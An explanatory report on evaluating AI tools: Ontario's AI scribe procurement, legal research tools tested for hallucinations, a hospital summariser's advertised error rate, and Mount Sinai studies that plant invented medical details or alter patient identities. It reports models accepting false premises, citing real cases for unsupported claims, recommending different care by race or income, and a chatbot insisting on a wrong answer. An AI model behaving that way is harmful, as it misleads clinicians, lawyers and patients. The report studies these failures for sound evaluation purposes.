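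The auditors recommended both heavier weights and minimum scores for accuracy, bias, security and privacy. The minimum scores matter more, because when the pass mark is 70%, a bidder can score zero on any criterion worth up to 30% of the points and still pass with full marks on the rest. Even if Supply Ontario had multiplied the weight of accuracy by five, to 100 points out of 610, a scribe with worthless notes could have passed. The only criterion that reached 30% was presence in Ontario. A company that scored zero on it would have needed full marks on everything else to reach the pass mark of 371 out of 530.

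With a minimum score for accuracy, a vendor cannot make up for inaccurate notes by having a local office. The buyer must also decide how much inaccuracy to accept, which is difficult. If Supply Ontario had required 70% for accuracy as well, or 14 points out of 20, the average approved vendor would have failed. If it had required notes without any errors, no vendor would have qualified. A workable limit would have to account for severity, as the reviewers at Tortus did when they separated major errors from minor ones, so that recording the wrong drug would disqualify a scribe but a trivial mistake would not. Supply Ontario could also have told the vendors what was wrong and tested them again on new recordings before approving any of them.

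### Bias controls that nobody tested

To assess bias, Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how their organisations control it and did not require any test results. The average score of 6 out of 10 therefore reflects how convincingly the vendors wrote about the subject. The auditors' main concern is that scribes may misunderstand people with accents. Supply Ontario was already using simulated recordings, so it could have tested for this by adding accented versions of the same script.

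The agency relied on the vendors' word for other safeguards too. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside security audit report or certificate, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessment, though all of them declared that they had the documents. Supply Ontario also didn't ask for proof when the vendors confirmed that patient data stays in Canada.

The auditors found a similar problem in another purchase, although test results were available for that one. The province plans to let people prove their identity online with the Document Verification Service, which uses facial recognition to check a live video of the user. The service may eventually control access to social assistance and health programmes. The vendor tested it on 214 people in 2022 and wrote in its report that the group was "too small" and not diverse enough. A second test, in 2023, examined whether the software could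 detect attempts to fool it, but included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. Ontario's directive on AI requires testing on representative data, but the responsible ministry did not challenge either report. When the auditors finished their work in November 2025, the ministry had no plan for better tests or for monitoring bias after the launch.

A sample of 214 might be large enough to estimate an overall error rate, but it is too small to estimate reliable rates for separate groups. If one person in 20 belonged to a particular minority, the test would have included about 11 of them. Even if the software had accepted all 11, the true rate of wrongful rejections in that group could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 24%. The ministry has since told the auditors that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it with more diverse users and giving people the option to prove their identity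 in person. The auditors have not yet verified this.

### The replies from the government and Supply Ontario

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, rejected the criticism of the scribes. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, a Canadian Press report, quotes him as saying that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, and that the errors had arisen only while the province was testing the software. The second argument is weak because, although evaluators did find the errors in a test, doctors could buy the tested products from April 2025, more than a year before Crawford spoke. Spence mentioned that her own doctor had recently used a scribe during her visit.

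The first argument has merit, since a doctor who corrects a draft does prevent harm. But review is a risk control, and someone should measure how well it works, for example by giving doctors drafts with known errors and counting how many they correct. Crawford said that scribes save doctors five to seven hours a week, but gave no figure for the errors that doctors catch. Omissions, which affected the most vendors in Ontario's test, are easy for a reviewer to miss. *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) argues that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy, and urges patients to refuse the technology.

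OntarioMD instructs doctors in its guidelines to review the notes, but the software isn't required to include a step where they confirm they have done so. The auditors want a compulsory sign-off, and Supply Ontario has agreed to look into whether it is feasible. A sign-off would at least create a record, though a doctor could tick the box without reading the note.

Supply Ontario refused to give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy in future purchases, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already give them enough. This is hard to accept for accuracy, because the mandatory stage consisted of the vendors' own declarations, and scribes from companies that had promised comprehensive notes later left out key details in 17 of 20 cases.

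Supply Ontario agreed to the more useful half of the recommendation, which was to set minimum thresholds for future AI systems. However, it said their purpose was to make sure that "security and privacy controls are emphasized" and did not mention accuracy. If it sets thresholds only for security and privacy, a scribe that scores zero for accuracy could pass again. The agency also agreed to require bias test results in future and to consider live demonstrations.

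### What has happened since May 2026

These promises do not change the status of the 20 vendors already on the list. In January 2026, four months before the auditors published their findings, Supply Ontario invited more companies to join the list, according to its *News and Updates* (2026).

Spence presented the audit in June to a working group, and the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) summarizes the discussion. By then the government had said it had acted on some of the recommendations, but the summary does not name them. The auditor's office will check progress after two years and again after five, so its first follow-up is due around the time the scribe arrangement expires. Participants also noted that the findings apply to products in use up to the summer of 2025 and that the technology changes quickly. Newer versions may well be better, and Ontario could find out fairly cheaply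 by giving the vendors fresh recordings.

The two doctors writing in Healthy Debate were more concerned about the province's next major health purchase, a shared medical records system, and wanted Ontario to apply the lessons from the AI scribes before bidding began. Santis Health's *Rapid Recap* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, reports that the government opened the bidding on July 15, with Supply Ontario among the agencies involved. Supply Ontario promised thresholds for "AI-related systems", so they may not apply to the records system.

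Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded body, has shown that stricter testing is practical. Its national programme offered up to 10,000 clinicians a free scribe licence for a year. Its advisers helped test the vendors' products and watched live demonstrations, which Ontario had not required. An evaluation of the programme found that about 90% of clinicians considered the tool valuable and roughly three-quarters saved time. Most of the working group's members thought that investing too little in health AI was a greater risk than adopting it more widely, as long as safeguards keep up with adoption. These benefits are reasons to buy scribes, but clinicians' satisfaction doesn't show that the notes are correct.

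### England's safety documents

The first version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) came out on April 27, 2025, the day Ontario's arrangement took effect. NHS England requires each hospital or practice to make its own case that a scribe is safe to use there, whereas Ontario compared vendors centrally and left doctors to deal with the consequences.

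A hospital has to appoint a clinical safety officer and follow a national standard, DCB0160. The standard requires the hospital to keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the hospital controls it, and to write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The supplier has to produce similar documents under a companion standard, DCB0129. The hospital must also assess the risks to patients' data and plan how it will monitor the scribe.

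In the current version, NHS England tells hospitals to ask suppliers for evidence of their rates of errors and omissions, and to confirm that the product works for people with different accents. Hospitals should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A pilot may last at most four months and does not exempt anyone from the rules. SSLMCs, a body representing family doctors, reported that NHS England also told the health service in June 2025 not to use scribes that failed to comply. Ontario's doctors can still use unapproved scribes.

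But NHS England, like NIST, leaves each organisation to set its own limits. Its national registry of suppliers is "self-certified", and NHS England checks only that the paperwork is complete and does not endorse the products. As in Ontario, much depends on what vendors declare about themselves, but an English hospital, unlike one in Ontario, has a named person who must read the evidence and write down why the remaining risk is acceptable.

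The English rules have also become looser in one respect. The law firm Burges Salmon explained that, under the original guidance, a scribe that summarised consultations for medical use counted as a medical device and needed certification. Ontario's auditors presented this requirement as a model. Eleven weeks after they published their report, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with the medicines regulator, announced that some scribes are not medical devices. These can include products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Scribes that support diagnosis or treatment still count as devices, and the two NHS safety standards apply to both kinds.

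England, too, now relies on the doctor's review, in its case as a reason for lighter regulation. The letter does treat that review as fallible, and asks boards to consider automation bias and to train staff to expect inaccuracies. A scribe that passed a test in 2025 may be running on a different model a year later, and the letter also asks boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance throughout the contract, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

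### The US memo on high-impact AI

The US government has tried to require agencies to test the AI they use. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), a law review article from Stanford University, describes its requirements. The memo replaced two categories from the Biden administration with a single class of "high-impact AI". The earlier categories had covered systems whose output was a principal basis for decisions about people's safety or key interests, such as their eligibility for benefits.

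Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system under realistic conditions. It must also write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality. A reviewer inside the agency but independent of the project checks the assessment for gaps. Once the system is running, the agency monitors it for changes. A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, requires contracts that let agencies carry out these tests.

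An agency that followed these rules would have required more evidence than a description of bias controls. However, Ho and colleagues describe duties to test, and the agency still decides what result is good enough. The memos apply only to federal agencies, and the next administration can withdraw them because they are not statutes. It is also unclear whether a scribe would count as high-impact. If the class works like the older categories, an agency might argue that the doctor's judgement, not the draft note, is the principal basis for treating a patient.

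### Independence, funding and the power to refuse

Ho and colleagues describe a law school that was about to license a generative AI platform. The school had experts in AI governance and a committee on AI, yet the licence barred it from any "test or review" of the system. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues think the clause may have been standard in all the vendor's contracts, in which case less attentive customers have probably signed it. They want Congress and OMB to declare such clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

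They argue more broadly that US law already gives agencies plenty of authority to evaluate AI, but that agencies lack independence and money. On independence, they describe how agencies that set their own performance goals learned to choose goals they could meet. The Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo was "over target" on every measure. The measures included the system's uptime and the value of the drugs seized, but not its accuracy or false positives. Ontario's scoring had a similar defect, because vendors could earn most of their points on criteria that had little to do with the accuracy of the notes.

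On funding, the article reports that the US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. A federal commission recommended letting agencies spend a small share of their programme budgets on evaluation, but Congress left this out of the 2018 law that required agencies to evaluate more. The article proposes a philanthropic fund and an independent institute for testing AI, modelled on MDRC, a nonprofit that has run trials of American social programmes since the 1970s.

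They particularly favour randomised trials, in which some staff work with the AI tool and others without it. In a trial with Colorado's labour department, in which Ho and Martin took part, staff who handled benefit claims liked an AI assistant, and results were better than in the past. But comparison with the control group did not show the time savings the researchers had expected. Figures like Crawford's five to seven hours may therefore be misleading unless they come from a comparison with doctors who worked without a scribe.

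So much testing might slow the adoption of useful tools, and Ho and colleagues concede that procedure for its own sake is a real danger. But they suggest, as a possibility rather than a finding, that evaluation could speed up the spread of products that work, because buyers would know which ones they are. Ho and colleagues also run evaluations of this kind for a living, so they would benefit from the funding they recommend.

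Ontario's experience fits their argument only in part. The vendors controlled how the notes were made, which compromised the test's independence, but the graders were clinicians from public bodies with no product to sell. A better test would not have cost much either. At the rates Tortus paid its reviewers, having two doctors check 100 notes from each of 20 vendors would cost about £20,000, plus the cost of the recordings. But even that test would have changed little, because although the clinicians found the errors, Ontario's scoring rules limited the deduction for them to 20 of a vendor's 530 points.

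## Vendors' accuracy claims put to the test: legal research tools and a hospital summariser

Supply Ontario took its vendors' word on bias and on much of their security. Law firms and hospitals often have little more than advertising to go on when they buy AI tools. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University tested legal research tools whose makers advertised them as free, or nearly free, of hallucinations. The same year, the Texas attorney general disputed the error rate that a company advertised for its hospital software.

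### The Stanford test

Lawyers search databases for cases and statutes that support their arguments in court. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated this market in the US, and both launched AI research tools between October 2023 and January 2024. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters said in an interview that the method behind its tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that neither company had given clear evidence for its claims, so they tested the tools themselves.

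The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them before the test, so they could not select questions after seeing which ones made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice papers for the bar exam. Another 70 concerned points on which courts disagree or the law has changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel.

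Between March and May 2024, the team put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a legal database. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated access, and the researchers pasted in every question by hand. They graded each answer for correctness and checked whether the cited sources supported it. They called an answer accurate if it passed both checks, and hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what the tool said. They called it incomplete if the tool declined to respond, did not address the question, or gave correct information without a source.

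| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but a lawyer would have found them very different to use. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on Thomson Reuters's own guides and articles, and it did not fully answer most questions. Its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced almost half the time.

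With 202 questions, the 95% interval is about 12% to 22% for a rate of 17% and about 27% to 40% for Westlaw's 33%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Grading adds some uncertainty too. A fourth person, working only from the written rules, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 41.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If every word carried the same risk, a tool that hallucinated in 21% of its 219-word answers would hallucinate in about 31% of 350-word answers. Length could therefore account for a little under half of the gap between 21% and 44%.

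All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. The comparison may slightly overstate their advantage, though, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages a model to answer when it is unsure.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

Many of the hallucinations cited real cases. One answer from Lexis+ AI was that if a driver cannot produce identification, the police may search the places in the car where a wallet might be hidden. The answer cited *People v. Lopez*, the California decision that overturned this rule. Westlaw's tool misstated a US Supreme Court holding on the repayment of fraudulent loans, giving the exact opposite of what the court had decided.

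Magesh and colleagues call such answers misgrounded when the statement is correct but the source does not support it, and incorrect when the statement is false. Both count as hallucinations. LexisNexis's slogan can still be true when an answer contains either kind of error, because the link leads to a real document. The researchers point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations.

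These errors take more work to catch than invented cases. A lawyer who looks up an invented case finds nothing, but with a real case the lawyer has to read it, compare it with the claim and check whether later decisions overrule it. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this problem with the Westlaw and Lexis tools. If a lawyer asks whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, a tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case that does not say what the tool claims. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore check whether the authority for each important claim supports it in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

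### Why retrieval reduces errors without removing them

The method Dahn praised is retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a database for documents relevant to the question, then passes them to the language model together with the question. The model can then work from those documents and rely less on what it learned in training.

Each step can fail. One bar exam question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depends on the law of negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material that used the same words and was about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A search can also turn up a document on the right subject from the wrong state, or one that a later ruling has made obsolete. A model can also misread the right document. In a case about the online game Second Life, the court described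 a promise the game's maker had made to its players, and Westlaw's tool presented that promise as the court's ruling.

Magesh and colleagues compared answers with the documents each tool had retrieved, and could often identify the cause of a hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's, and some hallucinations could have more than one cause. Improving retrieval would therefore have been a sensible risk control for LexisNexis, but it would have left most of Westlaw's errors in place.

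Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software suppressed citations to any decision Westlaw had flagged as bad law, but left the sentence based on it in the answer. This apparent control may have made errors harder to catch, because lawyers had no citation to check for claims that were particularly likely to be false.

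### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters complained the team had tested the wrong product, because Ask Practical Law AI is not meant for research into cases and statutes. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the study, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the team added the tool to the study. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

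Dahn responded in a statement published by Thomson Reuters. He wrote that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests on the kinds of questions customers ask, and that the Stanford set included kinds they rarely or never ask. In the company's tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. That procedure is sound, but outsiders cannot check the result without the questions and answers. Even if the figure is right, about one answer in ten was not accurate. Dahn's "nearly zero" is defensible only as a claim about invented cases and statutes, which he went on to discuss in the interview.

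Magesh and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their rates as an estimate of how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in everyday work. Only the vendors know what lawyers typically ask. They tested whether retrieval had solved the hallucination problem, as the advertising implied, and a varied set of difficult questions is enough to test that.

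LexisNexis objected that the researchers defined hallucination too broadly, that its own data showed a much lower rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April, after most of the testing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* nevertheless uses the study as marketing, advertising that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as its competitor's tool, which here means Ask Practical Law AI.

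Greg Lambert, an executive at the law firm Jackson Walker, was among the first to criticise the choice of product. But he also told Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that the vendors had over-promised and could no longer excuse errors by saying the technology would improve.

### Newer tests of legal AI

The technology has improved since the Stanford study, and the rates it reported are now out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises lawyers to read the study with caution because it appears to describe older versions of the products.

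The most direct successor is *VLAIR*, a report by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. In July 2025 the company put 200 legal research questions to three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Large law firms supplied the questions and model answers. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who or what had written it.

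The specialised tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. With the graders' marks for sources and presentation included, the AI products averaged 74% to 78% and the lawyers averaged 69%. The lawyers may have lost marks for brevity, since a short answer could omit points in the model answer. All but one participant did worse on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

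These scores allow partial credit and do not distinguish false answers from incomplete ones, so they can't be compared with Stanford's hallucination rates. Participation was also voluntary. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose claims started the dispute, did not opt in, and that a third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed. If vendors can withdraw after a test, the published average will tend to be too high. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

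Thomson Reuters has since built its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed the company's assistant on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the Thomson Reuters vice president responsible for the assistant's reliability, so the vendor is again testing its own product. Few customers can do this testing themselves. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing a product without developing hard metrics, because checking the output took so much work.

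Academic researchers can avoid the access problem by building their own systems. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models, on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support.

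The best system overall combined GPT-5 with keyword search. On data protection law, 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20% of the answers contained a hallucination. When the same model used a different search method, that share rose to 36%, so a buyer learns little about a product's reliability from knowing which model it uses.

### Why refusals must be scored

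A tool can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions, and software that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. Counting only correct answers, on the other hand, encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this way of scoring is a major reason why hallucinations persist. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model that always guesses will then outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure, and developers who train for high scores will train their models to guess.

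Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, so they were describing their own industry's habits. Their theory also covers errors that arise earlier, when a model first learns from text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say when it doesn't know, but only if the scoring makes that worthwhile.

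Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions and to set the penalty to match. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6 points by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3) and should decline, while one that is 90% sure can expect to gain 0.6.

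Applying this rule to the Stanford results, with zero points for incomplete answers, gives these scores per 100 questions:

| Tool | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 9 | −57 | −255 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 3 | −31 | −133 |
| A tool that never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

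Westlaw's tool scores higher than Ask Practical Law AI when the penalty for errors is small, but lower once the target t exceeds about 0.58. At 0.9, all three tools score worse than a tool that never answers. The tools were not told how they would be scored and might have answered less often if they had been. Still, the table shows that their ranking depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Choosing t, like setting an acceptability criterion, is a judgement the buyer has to make before looking at the results.

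Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured how well current models decline to pick an answer when none of the options is right. Each of 5,314 test items contained a passage from a US court opinion and a list of possible holdings (statements of what an earlier court had decided). The model had to pick the holding that belonged in the passage or choose "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct. Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The six were mostly small, inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better.

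Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, compared with 38% for the best generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Jev also chose "none of these" in 26% of the items that did contain the right holding, compared with less than 8% for Gemini. Jev therefore produced about 130 fewer wrong citations than Gemini in the altered items but at least 660 more needless lookups in the others, or about five extra lookups for each wrong citation avoided. These counts leave out cases in which a model picked the wrong holding although the right one was on the list. The extra lookups might well be acceptable to a lawyer who risks a court sanction, but perhaps not to someone doing a quick first search.

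Another control is to use two models together. Demir accepted a generative model's answer only if a decision model agreed with it, and sent the rest to a person. The number of wrong citations halved when the answers were handled this way.

### The hospital summariser and its advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that the company had announced generating more than 5.4 million summaries. Its advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations at under 0.001% and that of "severe" ones at under 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate.

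The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might violate the state's law against deceptive trade practices (Troutman Pepper, 2024). The two sides settled in September 2024. Under the agreement, Pieces must either clearly disclose how it defines the metrics in its advertising (Manatt, *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*) or have a third party substantiate them (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*).

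Pieces denied any violation and told The HIPAA Journal that it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement therefore does not establish whether the advertised rate was true. Pieces also told the journal that the agreement runs for five years, though the attorney general can end it after one. Healthcare Dive reports that the company stressed that the settlement was not financial.

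The quoted figures also lack a unit. If the rate was per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations. If it was per sentence, and the summaries were as long as the notes in the Tortus experiments, there could be more than 1,500. The definition of "severe" matters just as much, because a company can reach almost any rate by counting fewer kinds of error as severe. A duty to disclose definitions addresses both problems.

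It does not tell a hospital how much testing stands behind the number. For that there is a simple calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose that reviewers check n randomly chosen outputs and find no severe error. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

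n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3,

and because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. It thus takes a clean sample of about 300,000 outputs to support a claim of "under 1 in 100,000". Checking 100,000 and finding nothing would not be enough, since a product whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of passing that test.

A single severe error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 outputs. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss a severe error. If they catch only half, they need twice as many outputs. Tortus paid about £10 per note for reviews by two doctors. At that price, checking 300,000 summaries would cost about £3 million. A company could afford this, but a hospital that sees such a low rate advertised should ask how many outputs somebody actually read. Thomson Reuters's benchmark has the same problem on a smaller scale. Even a flawless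 result on all 50 tasks would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

### Courts and liability for false output

When hallucinations end up in court filings, judges have mostly dealt with the people who filed them. Demir cites a public tracker that had recorded 2,203 such matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that a promise of hallucination-free links does not cover. Demir also mentions a federal court that in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

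In February 2025, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three UK cases involving suspected AI hallucinations or fake citations. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his collection had reached 100 entries by October 2026. People without a lawyer account for 64% of the entries, and lawyers or law firms for 18%. Lee warns that the collection includes suspected and disputed cases and that an entry does not prove anyone used AI. The tracker can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The total could rise even if the tools were improving, if more people used them or more judges checked citations.

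Companies can be liable too. Magesh and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that was held liable for negligent misrepresentation over what its chatbot told a customer. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 analysis for IAPP, Cai writes that courts in China, Germany and the US increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations.

That is a narrower responsibility than liability for every false statement, and in one of Cai's cases the provider won. A Chinese chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus, insisted that it was right, and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the provider, because an AI system is not a legal person. It also ruled that a chatbot is a service, so the provider is liable only if it was at fault,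 whereas liability for a defective product might be automatic. The court found no fault, because the provider had warned users about the system's limitations and taken measures against hallucinations. The student had also not shown any actual harm.

Under a fault standard, a provider that has measured its errors and tested its safeguards can use its records of that work in its defence. The same records could count against the provider if it knew its error rate was high and advertised a low one.

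## Medical chatbots tested with planted falsehoods and altered patient identities

Doctors and patients also put medical questions to general chatbots, and the details they type may be wrong. A colleague may have copied an old diagnosis into the record, or a patient may have misheard the name of a drug. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group and medical school in New York, test language models by planting a false detail in a case and counting how often a model accepts it. In another test, they change the patient's identity but not the medical facts, and check whether the recommendations change. They have since repeated both tests on a newer model, with results that would have been hard to predict from the earlier ones.

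### Invented tests and diseases

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) used 300 short descriptions of imaginary patients. Physicians had checked the descriptions, each of which contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

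The researchers ran six models under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs. The first condition used the models' default settings. The second added a caution to the prompt. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes this caution as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The third set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero.

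Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that the team counted a hallucination if the model endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A model passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or left the detail out of its answer. The last rule is lenient, because an answer that ignores a mistake in a patient's record doesn't alert the doctor to it.

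With default settings, the models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 53%, and Distilled-DeepSeek had the highest, at over 80%. The caution cut the average to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, which suggests that the models usually accepted the planted detail because that was the most probable response, not because of random sampling.

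With 300 cases, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's error rate runs from about 47% to 59% without the caution and from 18% to 28% with it, so chance can't explain the improvement. Adding one line of text is about as easy as a risk control can be, but GPT-4o still got more than one case in five wrong.

Reminders also make models less likely to follow unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment with 20 models that anyone can download. Each case came with a list of safe and potentially harmful actions. The models chose a potentially harmful action 16.6% of the time without a reminder, and 10.1% of the time when a reminder encouraged them to verify the request or escalate it. All but one model improved.

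That experiment produced more than 10 million outputs from only 601 cases, 501 of which were variants of 50 templates. Running the same cases again makes the estimated rate for those cases more precise, but doesn't show whether the rate holds for other patients.

### One case, many patients

In April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested whether nine AI models treated patients unequally. The models assessed 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that gave the same clinical information but described the patient differently, for example as Black, homeless, gay or rich. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

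*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often than the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for others. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them.

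The design applies counterfactual fairness, under which a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Nobody can observe the same human patient with a different identity, but an evaluator can change the demographic label in a case and run the model again. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* uses pairs of matched cases and attributes any difference in diagnosis within a pair to the demographic change.

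That is too strong for a single pair, because a model's answers also vary at random. In the study of unsafe instructions, about a fifth of the groups of ten repeated runs contained more than one category of response. Omar, Soffer and colleagues had enough cases to average out this variation.

Most of these studies come from one group of researchers, so independent work is important. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined combinations of sex and race in emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and found pervasive bias. It also found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar kinds of patients better than conventional machine learning did, so a hospital might have reason to want the system despite its bias.

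### The same tests on GPT-5

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests on GPT-5, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4o. For the identity test, they used 500 emergency vignettes, showing the model each one once with each of 32 identity labels and once with none. GPT-5 answered four questions about each version, on urgency, further testing, level of treatment and the need for a mental health assessment.

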